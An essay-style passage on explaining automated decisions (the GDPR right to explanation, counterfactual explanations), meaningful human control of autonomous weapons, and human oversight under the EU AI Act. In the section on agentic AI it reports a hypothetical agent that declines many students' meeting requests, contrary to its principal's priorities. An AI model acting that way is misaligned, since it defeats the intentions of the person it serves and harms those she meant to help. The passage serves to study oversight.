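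The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice found that law incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

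### Counterfactual explanations

The Court's suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanations that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). By their definition, the person learns which variables' values led to her result, and is given other values that would have led to a different result if everything else had stayed the same. They wanted this to help her understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The bank only has to run its network on altered data, without knowing how the network works, and it reveals little that a competitor could copy.

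Most true counterfactuals are useless. The applicant would have got her loan with an income of 300,000 euros, but she gains nothing from hearing so. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the *closest* set of data that would have given the desired result, by solving

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data, f the system and y′ the result she wanted. The squared term grows as the system's output for the altered data gets further from y′, and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term, and the program raises it until the difference between the output and y′ is small enough to ignore.

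To measure distance, they divide each change by how much that variable typically differs between people (its median absolute deviation) and add up the results. Otherwise a change of one euro would count as much as a change of one year. Suppose the typical differences among the bank's customers are 10,000 euros of income, one missed payment, and four years at an address. The applicant earns 38,000 euros and has 19 − 4 + 3 = 18 points, but needs 20.

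| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 euros more income | 21 − 4 + 3 = 20 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 |
| One missed payment fewer | 19 − 2 + 3 = 20 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Two more years at the address | 19 − 4 + 5 = 20 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| 2,000 euros more and one more year | 20 − 4 + 4 = 20 | 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 |

The program would pick the extra 4,000 euros. With λ at 1, it would stop slightly short, at an income of 41,800 euros and a score of 19.9, because gaining the last tenth of a point would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty for missing the target score. With λ at 10, it would stop at 41,980 euros, and as λ grows, the income would approach 42,000 euros.

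### Choosing among several true answers

All four rows of the table are true, but their ranking depends on facts unrelated to the applicant. If the other customers' incomes typically differed by 5,000 euros instead of 10,000, the distance for extra income would double to 0.8. The program would then report that she needed two more years at her address, even though her circumstances and the formula were the same.

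Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a variable's spread across a population is a poor guide to how hard it is for a given person to change it. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may find it much easier to stay in her flat for two years than to earn another 4,000 euros.

Someone has to choose which counterfactuals to give a person, and usually the bank does. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several, which helps if there are three variables. With thirty variables there could be thousands of combinations, and a person who received them all would have too many to make sense of.

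A lender's interests may also affect which explanation it gives. Suppose its model refused five part-time workers whom it would have accepted had they worked full-time, and each would also have got the loan with 6,000 euros more income. The lender could send all five a letter that mentions only income. Every letter would be true, but none of the five would have reason to suspect that their working hours had counted against them.

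The same method can expose such a pattern if whoever runs it wants to. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a model that predicted law students' grades. For some black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race as well as their test score, so the model was evidently using race. A legislator could require every letter to state whether changing only one of certain characteristics, such as sex, age or working hours, would have reversed the decision. A bank could check this automatically for each applicant, and an inspector could repeat the check. But the check would miss a network that infers a person's sex from what she buys, because changing the entry for sex would not change the decision.

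### Advice that a person can't act on

How useful a counterfactual is to the applicant depends on whether she wants to qualify later or dispute the decision now. She can't go back and pay a bill she missed last year, so "one missed payment fewer" is nearly useless as advice. But if the second missed payment was a bill she had refused to pay because it was wrong, getting that entry removed would give her the 20 points at once. If the bank had told her only about her income, she would never have known how much depended on that entry.

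Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu proposed restricting the search to changes that the person could make, to help people who want to qualify later. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), they tell the program which variables are fixed and which can move in only one direction, so that it never advises anyone to become younger. Following the advice could still hurt the application, for example if an applicant moved for a better-paid job and lost her years at the old address.

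*Algorithmic Recourse* (Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, 2021) addresses this by searching for actions instead of altered data and working out everything that each action would change. This is the right thing to compute, but it requires a causal model of the applicant's life. Few banks have such a model, and few applicants would want their bank to have one.

A counterfactual describes a past decision and does not guarantee the outcome of the next one. If the bank raises its passing score from 20 to 22 while the applicant is working her way up to 42,000 euros, it will refuse her again when she reapplies. Legislators could require the bank to honour the counterfactual for, say, a year, although the bank could fairly object if defaults rose sharply in that time.

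### Why anyone is owed an explanation

Companies might owe people explanations even if the GDPR were repealed. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh gives the most developed argument that they would. She bases the right on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. To do this, people need to know how the institution's rules work so that they can plan, and enough about what happened to hold someone to account if something went wrong.

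Vredenburgh's argument concerns institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. If a friend won't lend the applicant money, she may want to know why, but he doesn't owe her an answer, and she can ask another friend. But it is hard to live without a phone, and CK never chose to deal with the company that rated her.

The argument supports a right to more explanation than the Court of Justice required. Vredenburgh thinks people are owed both causal explanations, of how the rules and the facts of their case led to the result, and normative ones, of why those rules are justified. The applicant could use a causal explanation to get a wrong entry removed. To argue that the bank shouldn't count moving house against her, she needs the bank's justification for doing so.

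In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the political community can tell that those who hold it are using it properly. If he is right, even a clear private letter to each applicant isn't enough, because other citizens can't judge the bank's practice from letters they never see. Vredenburgh's argument seems the better basis for an individual's right to an explanation, since it concerns what that individual loses without one, but Lazar's is a reason to publish something as well.

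### The case against the right

For years the best-known objection was that the law contained no such right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made it in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that only the non-binding recital mentions an explanation of a decision, and read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general. Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person, who needs it to exercise her other rights. The Court's reasoning in CK's case is close to theirs. The objection has failed as a claim about EU law, although it was a reasonable reading of the text at the time.

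Others deny that there is a moral right to an explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that people have no such right for most decisions and in most senses of "explanation". Elanor Taylor argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that people who ask for explanations of automated decisions want things that are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from the systems. She would rather judge the systems by their outcomes.

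Part of the difficulty is that an explanation can give a cause of a decision without giving a good reason for it. The applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address two years longer. Her short time there was a cause of the refusal, but that doesn't make it a good reason to refuse anyone, and if a neural network made the decision, no human ever weighed it as a reason. Nobody can tell her why an extra year counts for more at one income than at another, because there is no justification to report.

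But people at the bank did decide to give the network the applicant's address, to train it on certain past borrowers, and to refuse anyone whose estimated risk was 10% or more. They may or may not be able to defend those decisions, and most complaints about the policy will be about them. The applicant also needs to know what caused her refusal, since she can't ask whether it is fair to count her address until she knows that the bank counts it. So the objection is a good reason to require justifications as well as counterfactuals. It is a weaker reason to give up on explanations, especially for an applicant whose salary the system misread, because figures about outcomes won't show her the error.

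The danger of selective explanations is more serious in practice. A person who receives no explanation at least knows that she doesn't understand the decision, whereas the five part-time workers would think that they did. For them, a right to one true explanation chosen by the lender could be worse than no right. This is a reason to regulate how the lender chooses the explanation and to have someone outside the bank check that choice.

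### Testing the demand

To be coherent, the right must demand something definite that companies can provide, and providing it must serve the right's purpose. The Court has said that this purpose is to let people contest decisions effectively. Whether the right meets these conditions depends on which account of understanding is used.

| What understanding requires | Is the demand definite? | Can the bank meet it? | Does it help her contest the refusal? |
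|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the cause | Yes | Yes, with a true letter that she can follow | Yes if a fact about her is wrong, but not if the policy is unfair |
| Being able to use the explanation | Only if the rule names the abilities | For most readers, if the bank tests its letters | Yes, if the abilities include judging whether the refusal was right |
| Holding a simplified model that is true enough | Only if the rule names the purpose and the permitted error | Often, for cases close to hers | Yes, unless the errors fall on people like her |
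| Relying on someone who understands | Only if the rule says who, and what they may see | Yes, if the bank gives that person access | Yes, if she can get such help |

The table leaves out records of tested reliability because they would fail the last question. They also wouldn't satisfy Article 15, because a success rate doesn't show how the bank used this applicant's data.

The Court's phrase "actually applied" is a problem for simplified models, because it suggests that an explanation must be factive, or true, and a surrogate model doesn't do the same calculations as the network. A court could reasonably accept a surrogate that correctly identifies which changes would have reversed the person's result, and reject one that doesn't. The phrase makes most sense in light of CK's case, in which the company had apparently explained a score that nobody used. A bank that wants to be safe can test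 counterfactuals on the network itself, so that the ones it reports are true.

The Court's standard applies to the explanation, not to the reader's abilities. The company has to provide intelligible information, but it doesn't have to make sure that the reader understands it. This is sensible, because no bank can guarantee that a reader will understand its letter. But the standard includes no measure of intelligibility. Testing the letter on people similar to the bank's applicants would give a court better evidence than the judges' own impression of its style.

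### Who has to be able to contest

The Court requires an explanation that enables people to contest the decision, so a notice that only informs them is not enough. But it would be too demanding to require that every applicant be able to contest the decision alone. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to make much use of such rights. CK's case supports their warning. She had the help of a regulator, a lawyer and a court's expert, yet more than five years passed between the federal court's decision in her favour and the ruling in Luxembourg. A judge in Vienna then still had to apply that ruling.

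Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can already authorise a data protection non-profit, such as noyb, to complain or go to court for her, and member states may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. A representative has to understand more than the applicant does. The applicant can decide whether to dispute her refusal on the basis of her own data, two or three counterfactuals and the bank's reasons for using the factors that counted against her. To check whether the bank's letter is true, the representative needs roughly what the Vienna expert asked for and, if the model is a neural network, must also be able to run it on altered data.

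Where the company claims a trade secret, only the authority or the court may see that material. The applicant then depends on officials to understand it for her. She is justified in relying on them if they have no stake in the result and have staff who can test a network. If they just take the company's word for what is in the file, she is no better off than CK was with her excellent credit score. A legislator who wants the right to an explanation to be effective would therefore have to pay for such staff, as well as write rules about the letters applicants receive.

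A good representative can't make up for a bad notice, because people rarely seek help with a decision that seems to make sense. The five part-time workers would have read that they needed to earn more and looked no further. An organisation that collected all five letters might see that all the recipients worked part-time, but only if the law let it act for people who hadn't complained.

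## Meaningful human control of autonomous systems

People who want to regulate autonomous weapons care about what somebody understands before the weapon fires, because a fisherman it mistakes for an attacker can't dispute the decision afterwards, the way an applicant can if she thinks a bank misread her file. They usually call for *meaningful human control*, meaning control close enough that people can be held responsible for what the weapon does.

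### What the weapons drafts require

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group. Within a year the phrase was central to talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. It still has no generally accepted definition, and the United States has complained that it is too subjective and ambiguous to apply.

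The treaty's 128 parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. A weapon counts even if an operator has told it what kind of target to look for. The draft doesn't use the word "meaningful" and speaks instead of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Several passages concern what people must understand or foresee:

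- Nobody may use such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.
- States should ensure that the effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use".
- States should ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and likely effects "are understood". They should do this by testing the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and by training operators and the chain of command.
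- States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and written guidance, and train their personnel until they understand both the guidance and how far they can rely on the weapon's autonomy.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 (2023) is similar. It requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", and training that teaches operators and commanders what a weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do. Both texts are about the weapon's general behaviour, and neither requires anyone to know how the software picks out a target.

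### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

When the experts met for the last time, from 31 August 2026, their draft also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Delegates disagreed about how far this requirement should go. In the UN's automatic transcripts of the session, published as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia's delegate asked to add the qualifier "adequately", because a weapon needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The British delegate wanted its behaviour and outputs to be "explainable to those making decisions over the development and use of the system". This was better than most of the proposed wording because it identified who needs the explanation.

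On 3 September the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. It no longer required states to ensure an understanding of the weapon, only that the weapon "can be understood". According to the UN transcript, he explained that he made the change because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". In the same session, Chile's delegate regretted that the draft had dropped explainability while keeping the other three properties. The report that the group adopted the next day dropped those three as well, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. A week later, in den Bosch presented the report at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that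 its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and likely effects of these weapons "can be understood".

In den Bosch had a point, since no state can guarantee what an officer understands. But the new wording no longer implies that anybody has understood the weapon. A state could meet it if an engineer at the manufacturer could work out the weapon's likely effects given six months, even if the officer who launches it does not know them. States could instead have promised that every operator would pass a test, which they can ensure. The campaign Stop Killer Robots had described adequate understanding of a weapon's effects as "a key component of meaningful human control", but under the adopted wording that understanding is secured only if governments choose to secure it.

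The report isn't law either. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the report's references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't call for constant direct control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted states to negotiate a binding agreement in 2027, but the treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without agreement to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, states adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that talks will continue until 2028. The existing laws of war still bind any commander who uses an autonomous weapon, but they don't settle what the commander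 must understand about it.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The theory holds that people are responsible for what they do if they act through a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a man who takes the wrong coat is responsible if he would have left it after seeing someone else's name in it, but a sleepwalker is not, because he would have taken it anyway.

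Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions on a machine:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If their reasons were different, it would behave differently.
- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

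Suppose a navy guards a harbour with a gun that fires at fast boats without waiting for an operator. The commander wants to stop attackers and spare fishermen. The gun tracks his reasons if it holds fire when a fast boat is a trawler racing home, and if it would let through any boat with a white flag once he decided it should.

Tracking could hold even if nobody understood the gun. Its makers may have trained the software on thousands of hours of video and still be unable to say how it distinguishes a trawler from an attacker. They would need tests before they could justifiably believe that it does so reliably, but its reliability doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

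The tracing condition requires understanding. If the gun misjudges boats in fog and nobody at the manufacturer or in the navy can find this out, nobody meets the condition for what happens in fog. This understanding is objectual because it covers how the gun behaves across a range of circumstances, but it doesn't have to include the weights in the software.

Tracing also requires one person to understand both the machine and her own responsibility. An engineer may know about the fog but think of herself as a supplier with no say in where the navy puts its guns. The commander knows that he will face an inquiry if a fisherman dies, but nobody has told him about the fog. Between them they understand everything required, but neither meets the condition alone, though a phone call between them might be enough to fix this.

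Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept a person who is merely *in a position* to understand. Their wording is similar to In den Bosch's "can be understood", but it applies to a particular person. If the report about fog had lain unread on the commander's desk, he couldn't escape responsibility by saying he never opened it. The weaker wording is useful in such cases because otherwise an officer could avoid blame by deliberately learning nothing.

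### A car that hands back control

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the two conditions to dual-mode cars, which either a person or a computer can drive. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main distinction, which is between proximal and distal reasons. *Proximal* reasons are close to a single action, such as a reason to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and further off, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to every proximal reason and still ignore the distal ones. An inspector who tested only the brakes would miss the fault in a car that brakes for each pedestrian and keeps its distance from every lorry, but chooses an icy mountain road because it saves four minutes.

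Now suppose the driver is reading while the car does 130 km/h on a motorway. The car reaches roadworks it can't handle, sounds an alarm and gives her ten seconds to take the wheel. At 36 metres a second, it covers 360 metres in that time. If she needs fifteen seconds to look up, find her lane and see what is wrong, the car travels another 180 metres before she is ready to drive.

The car tracked her reasons well until the alarm. It then followed its designers' rule for handing over control, although pulling onto the hard shoulder would have served her plan to get home safely much better. The designers could make the car track her reasons better by having it slow down and stop if she doesn't respond, but she would understand no more about the car.

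It is harder to say whether the tracing condition holds. The driver is the obvious candidate to meet it, because she is in the driving seat and the law may treat her as in charge, but she meets it only if she understands that the car stops driving itself at roadworks, that she will then have ten seconds, and that ten seconds may be too few after half an hour with a book. A paragraph deep in the manual is hardly enough for her to understand this. After a hundred smooth journeys she is probably overconfident about the car, much as Rozenblit and Keil's students were about zips and locks.

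An engineer who has run handover trials with real drivers knows far more. If she also accepts that people may hold her responsible, she satisfies the tracing condition, and the car could be under meaningful human control while its driver understands very little. The engineer then has to answer for a crash at the roadworks, perhaps more than the driver. This seems right to me, and it is an advantage of the account over the simpler rule that whoever is nearest the controls is in control.

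### Whose reasons, and which action?

A drunk driver in a hurry may want her car to jump red lights. A car that obeyed would track the reasons that motivate her, but hardly anyone would call this meaningful control. According to Baum and colleagues, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp concludes that systems must track *normative* reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action whatever the person wants.

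A child in the road is a reason for anyone to brake. Veluwenkamp also argues that if a car responds only to reasons that everybody has, we can't tell from its behaviour whose control it is under, so tracking can't tell us who should answer for it. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons belong to people because of their roles. A commander has duties towards civilians near his targets that a shopkeeper in the same town doesn't have, and a weapon that responds to those duties tracks his reasons in particular. They concede that the account then covers only systems deployed by someone in such a role. This restriction matters little for armies, which assign everyone a role, but it matters more for an armed drone that a private person has assembled from parts.

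Another philosopher, Atay Kozlovski, objects that reasons may not settle what control requires. Suppose a boat that might carry explosives approaches the harbour with a family visible on deck. One careful officer would fire a warning shot and another would wait, and perhaps neither is making a mistake. The gun can respond to every reason that either officer has and still have to either fire the warning shot or wait, without any human having chosen which.

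The commander could make the choice in such cases himself, in advance, for example by setting the gun to wait or alert him whenever it detects people who don't look like combatants. But he can do this only for dilemmas he has foreseen, and he won't foresee many unless he knows how the gun behaves. So although a machine can track people's reasons without anyone understanding it, people who want it to do so in hard cases will usually need some understanding of it.

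### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to fly by hand at night and at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. They let the aircraft stall, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious mistakes, but other people had designed a system that handled routine flying and relied on humans in the most difficult conditions.

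A law that insists on human control could create more people in this position. An army can put an officer in front of a screen, give him a button marked "abort", and produce his name when something goes wrong. (Overseers of civilian systems face the same danger.)

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracing rules this out, because an officer who could not have known what the weapon would do doesn't meet the condition. On their account, Elish's cases are failures of meaningful human control. I think this is correct, but an inspector who visits the base will find the officer's name on a form, and she can't tell from the form what he understands. If a rule requires a responsible person, it should also require evidence that he understood the weapon before he took the post, and it should let him refuse the post if he didn't.

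### Ninety seconds to decide

Even a well-trained officer needs time to use what he understands. Because the Earth curves, a radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying 5 metres above it until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. (Engineers estimate this distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√20 + √5).) The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres a second, or about 30 seconds at 900. If ten of the faster missiles arrive together and the officer has to approve each shot, he has about three seconds for each.

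Some people conclude that human control of such weapons is a fiction. A case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly supports them. An American Patriot battery's software classified an approaching aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing two British airmen who were returning to base in a Tornado. Humans made the decision, but in that minute they did little more than act on the software's classification.

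However, more time might not have saved the airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The crew could read the screen but weren't prepared for the kind of mistake it displayed, which they could have learned about months earlier. An attack happens too fast for careful judgement, but much of the judgement that matters can be made beforehand.

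### Judgement before the system acts

Baum and colleagues develop this idea for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little oversight. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. In one week it declines many meeting requests, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Most of the refusals affect students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers mentoring one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this. She can't check every message without losing the benefit of having an agent, and by the time she sees the pattern, the students have gone without help.

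Baum and colleagues would therefore have her do most of her overseeing beforehand. She writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which sets out:

- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first when they conflict
- what it may and may not do in pursuing them
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which it must stop and hand the matter to her

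Afterwards she inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and starts again. She can still intervene while the agent is working, but mainly when a condition in the agenda requires it.

A manager who delegates to a person does something similar but has less to write down. She can ask her assistant whether he sees why students matter and tell from his answer whether he does. Baum and colleagues think a conversation with an AI agent offers no such assurance, so she has to spell out for the agent reasons that a human assistant would have picked up in the office.

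The harbour commander could write an agenda for his gun before a patrol, setting which waters it may fire into, at what hours, how many times, and when it must hold fire. He would have days rather than seconds to decide, so he could consult lawyers and run simulations. The December 2025 draft already listed limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and barred the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

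Someone who writes rules in advance has to understand more than an officer at a screen, who can react to a trawler when he sees it. The rule writer has to anticipate the trawler, and if he has never heard that the gun misjudges boats in fog, he will write no rule about fog. The method also relies on learning from mistakes, which does little harm when the mistake is a missed meeting. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulations before deployment. This would be essential for a weapon, since the first mistake in real use could kill a fisherman.

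In their view, the person who sets the agenda is answerable for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She owes people an account of her precautions, which is different from deserving punishment. She also had the time and authority to shape what the agent would do, which the pilots of flight 447 didn't. These differences keep her from being another moral crumple zone, but she risks becoming one if someone else writes the agenda and she only signs it.

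### What a commander has to understand

Tracing requires someone to understand "what the system can do", and whether this requirement is definite depends on the account of understanding. If knowing the facts is enough, the commander meets it once he has read in a reliable manual that the gun misjudges boats in fog. He might then switch the gun on one hazy morning without realizing that haze causes the same problem.

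Ability-based accounts of understanding make the condition much more definite. An examiner can describe a harbour, the weather and an approaching boat, then ask the commander what the gun will do, what would change its response, and whether he would use it there. Her examples should include some in which the gun fails for reasons that aren't obvious. The commander may well answer using a simplified rule, such as that the gun fires at anything fast that turns towards the quay. That is good enough if he also knows when the rule doesn't hold.

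Armed forces already examine crews in simulators, so they could meet such a standard for a gun with one narrow task. The standard would be much harder to meet for a weapon that plans its own missions, because examiners couldn't list the situations that matter. The test would also serve the purpose of requiring understanding, because a commander who passes can keep the gun out of places where it would kill the wrong people, and can't claim ignorance if he uses it there anyway.

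The commander can take the word of independent testers about the gun's weaknesses, provided they have a good record and say under what conditions they tested it. This is warranted deference, and no commander could do his job without it. But he can't leave it to the testers to judge whether this morning's haze is like the fog in their report, or whether stopping an attack is worth the risk to the boats now in the harbour. They aren't there, and the navy gave that judgement to him. He must also understand for himself that he is responsible.

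Deference therefore covers part of the tracing condition, and a rule should record which part. The testers could sign for the gun's behaviour under the conditions they tried, and the commander could sign that his mission falls within those conditions. An inquiry should start with the testers if the gun fails on a clear day that they had vouched for, and with the commander if he used it in fog. He has to settle these matters before he switches the gun on, because he can't consult the testers when a boat is 90 seconds away.

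## Human oversight of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or rank job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Someone who checks a bank's loan refusals, for example, usually has time to reread a file if she is unsure. Whether such oversight protects anyone depends partly on what the overseers understand.

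### What Articles 13 and 14 require

The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 14* give the current wording of the two main provisions. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a system (the provider) to make the system's operation transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions that state how accurate the system was in tests, which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. For the bank's network, the instructions might state that it is right for 95% of salaried applicants but only 80% of seasonal workers.

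Article 14 deals with the overseers. The provider must deliver the system in such a way that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

| Clause | What overseers must be enabled to do | Knowledge or ability |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies | Both |
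| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output (automation bias) | Knowledge that they keep in mind |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | Ability |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output | Ability, with the authority to use it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Ability, with a control that works |

An overseer can learn the system's limitations by reading the instructions, but to detect anomalies she needs abilities like those on Hills's list. For example, she has to be able to find the cause of a strange refusal.

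Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), groups clauses (a) and (c) under understanding the system, and the other three under being aware of one's autonomy over it. Automation bias, the subject of clause (b), fits the second group because an overseer who accepts every output automatically isn't deciding anything. Clause (b) is also the easiest to satisfy without any benefit. An overseer may know about automation bias and still be subject to it, just as people who know that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still see one as longer.

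Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for someone to understand the system, but doesn't require that anyone does. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. If the bank appoints a clerk who hasn't read the instructions, the provider may have complied with the law, but the bank hasn't. Giving deployers this duty improves on the UN experts' "can be understood", which left open who must ensure that anyone understands the system.

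None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them and the other high-risk rules to December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The regulation left Articles 13 and 14 unchanged but weakened Article 4, which concerns the AI literacy of staff in general. Organisations must now "take measures to support" this literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

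There is also no official guidance on what "properly understand" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### When a human reviewer counts

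In the EU, a bank can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having a clerk approve each decision. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. But in the United Kingdom and California, a decision can fall outside the special rules for automated decisions if it has a human reviewer, so those laws have to specify which reviewers count.

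The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define the phrase. It requires anyone applying the phrase to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and it lets the government specify cases that do or don't qualify. It doesn't state what the reviewer must understand.

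California's privacy regulator is more specific. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A human reviewer counts only if she:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
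- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of her analysis

The California rule is much easier to apply. A clerk counts under it if she sees "risk: 14%", knows that the bank's limit is 10%, reads the file and is free to approve the loan anyway. A clerk who can only forward complaints to head office doesn't count. But the first clerk would still count if she read every file and never noticed a mistake, because the rule covers what she knows and does, not how well she does it.

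Companies benefit if their reviewers count as human involvement under the rules. A Californian lender with such a reviewer doesn't have to give applicants the notice and other rights that the rules require for automated decisions. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe a similar incentive in European law, where the GDPR's protections against solely automated decisions don't apply once a human takes part. They call it "humanwashing" when people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without saying what the human does.

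### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about the system and the situation to judge when to intervene and how.
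- *Self-control.* She can decide on a course of action and follow through with it.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Suppose the bank's network has read a salary of 38,000 euros as 3,800 and refused the applicant. The overseer understands the network well enough to know that it makes this mistake with badly scanned payslips, so she has epistemic access, but the applicant may still not get the loan. The bank may have sent the refusal automatically, so that her correction ends up in a log that nobody reads. Or she may be on her three-hundredth file of the day and no longer able to concentrate. Or the bank may pay her per file and require a report each time she overrides the network, so she lets the refusal stand.

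Sterz and colleagues see this last problem as a risk of holding overseers accountable. Having to justify her decisions may make an overseer more careful, but it may also deter her from overriding an output when she can't easily explain why it is wrong. Combining roles can have a similar effect. A personnel manager who must find the best candidates and also watch for unfairness may be reluctant to shortlist someone the system ranked low.

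Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which four groups of three people with expertise in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for mistakes where they thought the AI was weak, or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops were too small to show which method catches more errors, but they suggest that knowing a system's weaknesses can also make the job more bearable.

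The four conditions also reveal gaps in Article 14. Sterz and colleagues match clauses (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and (d) and (e) to causal power and self-control, but find little in the law about intentions. This is understandable, since an inspector can't observe intentions directly, though she can find out what the bank rewards. They also note that the article requires overseers to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input. The misread salary is an input error, and an overseer who studied only the risk score might never find it.

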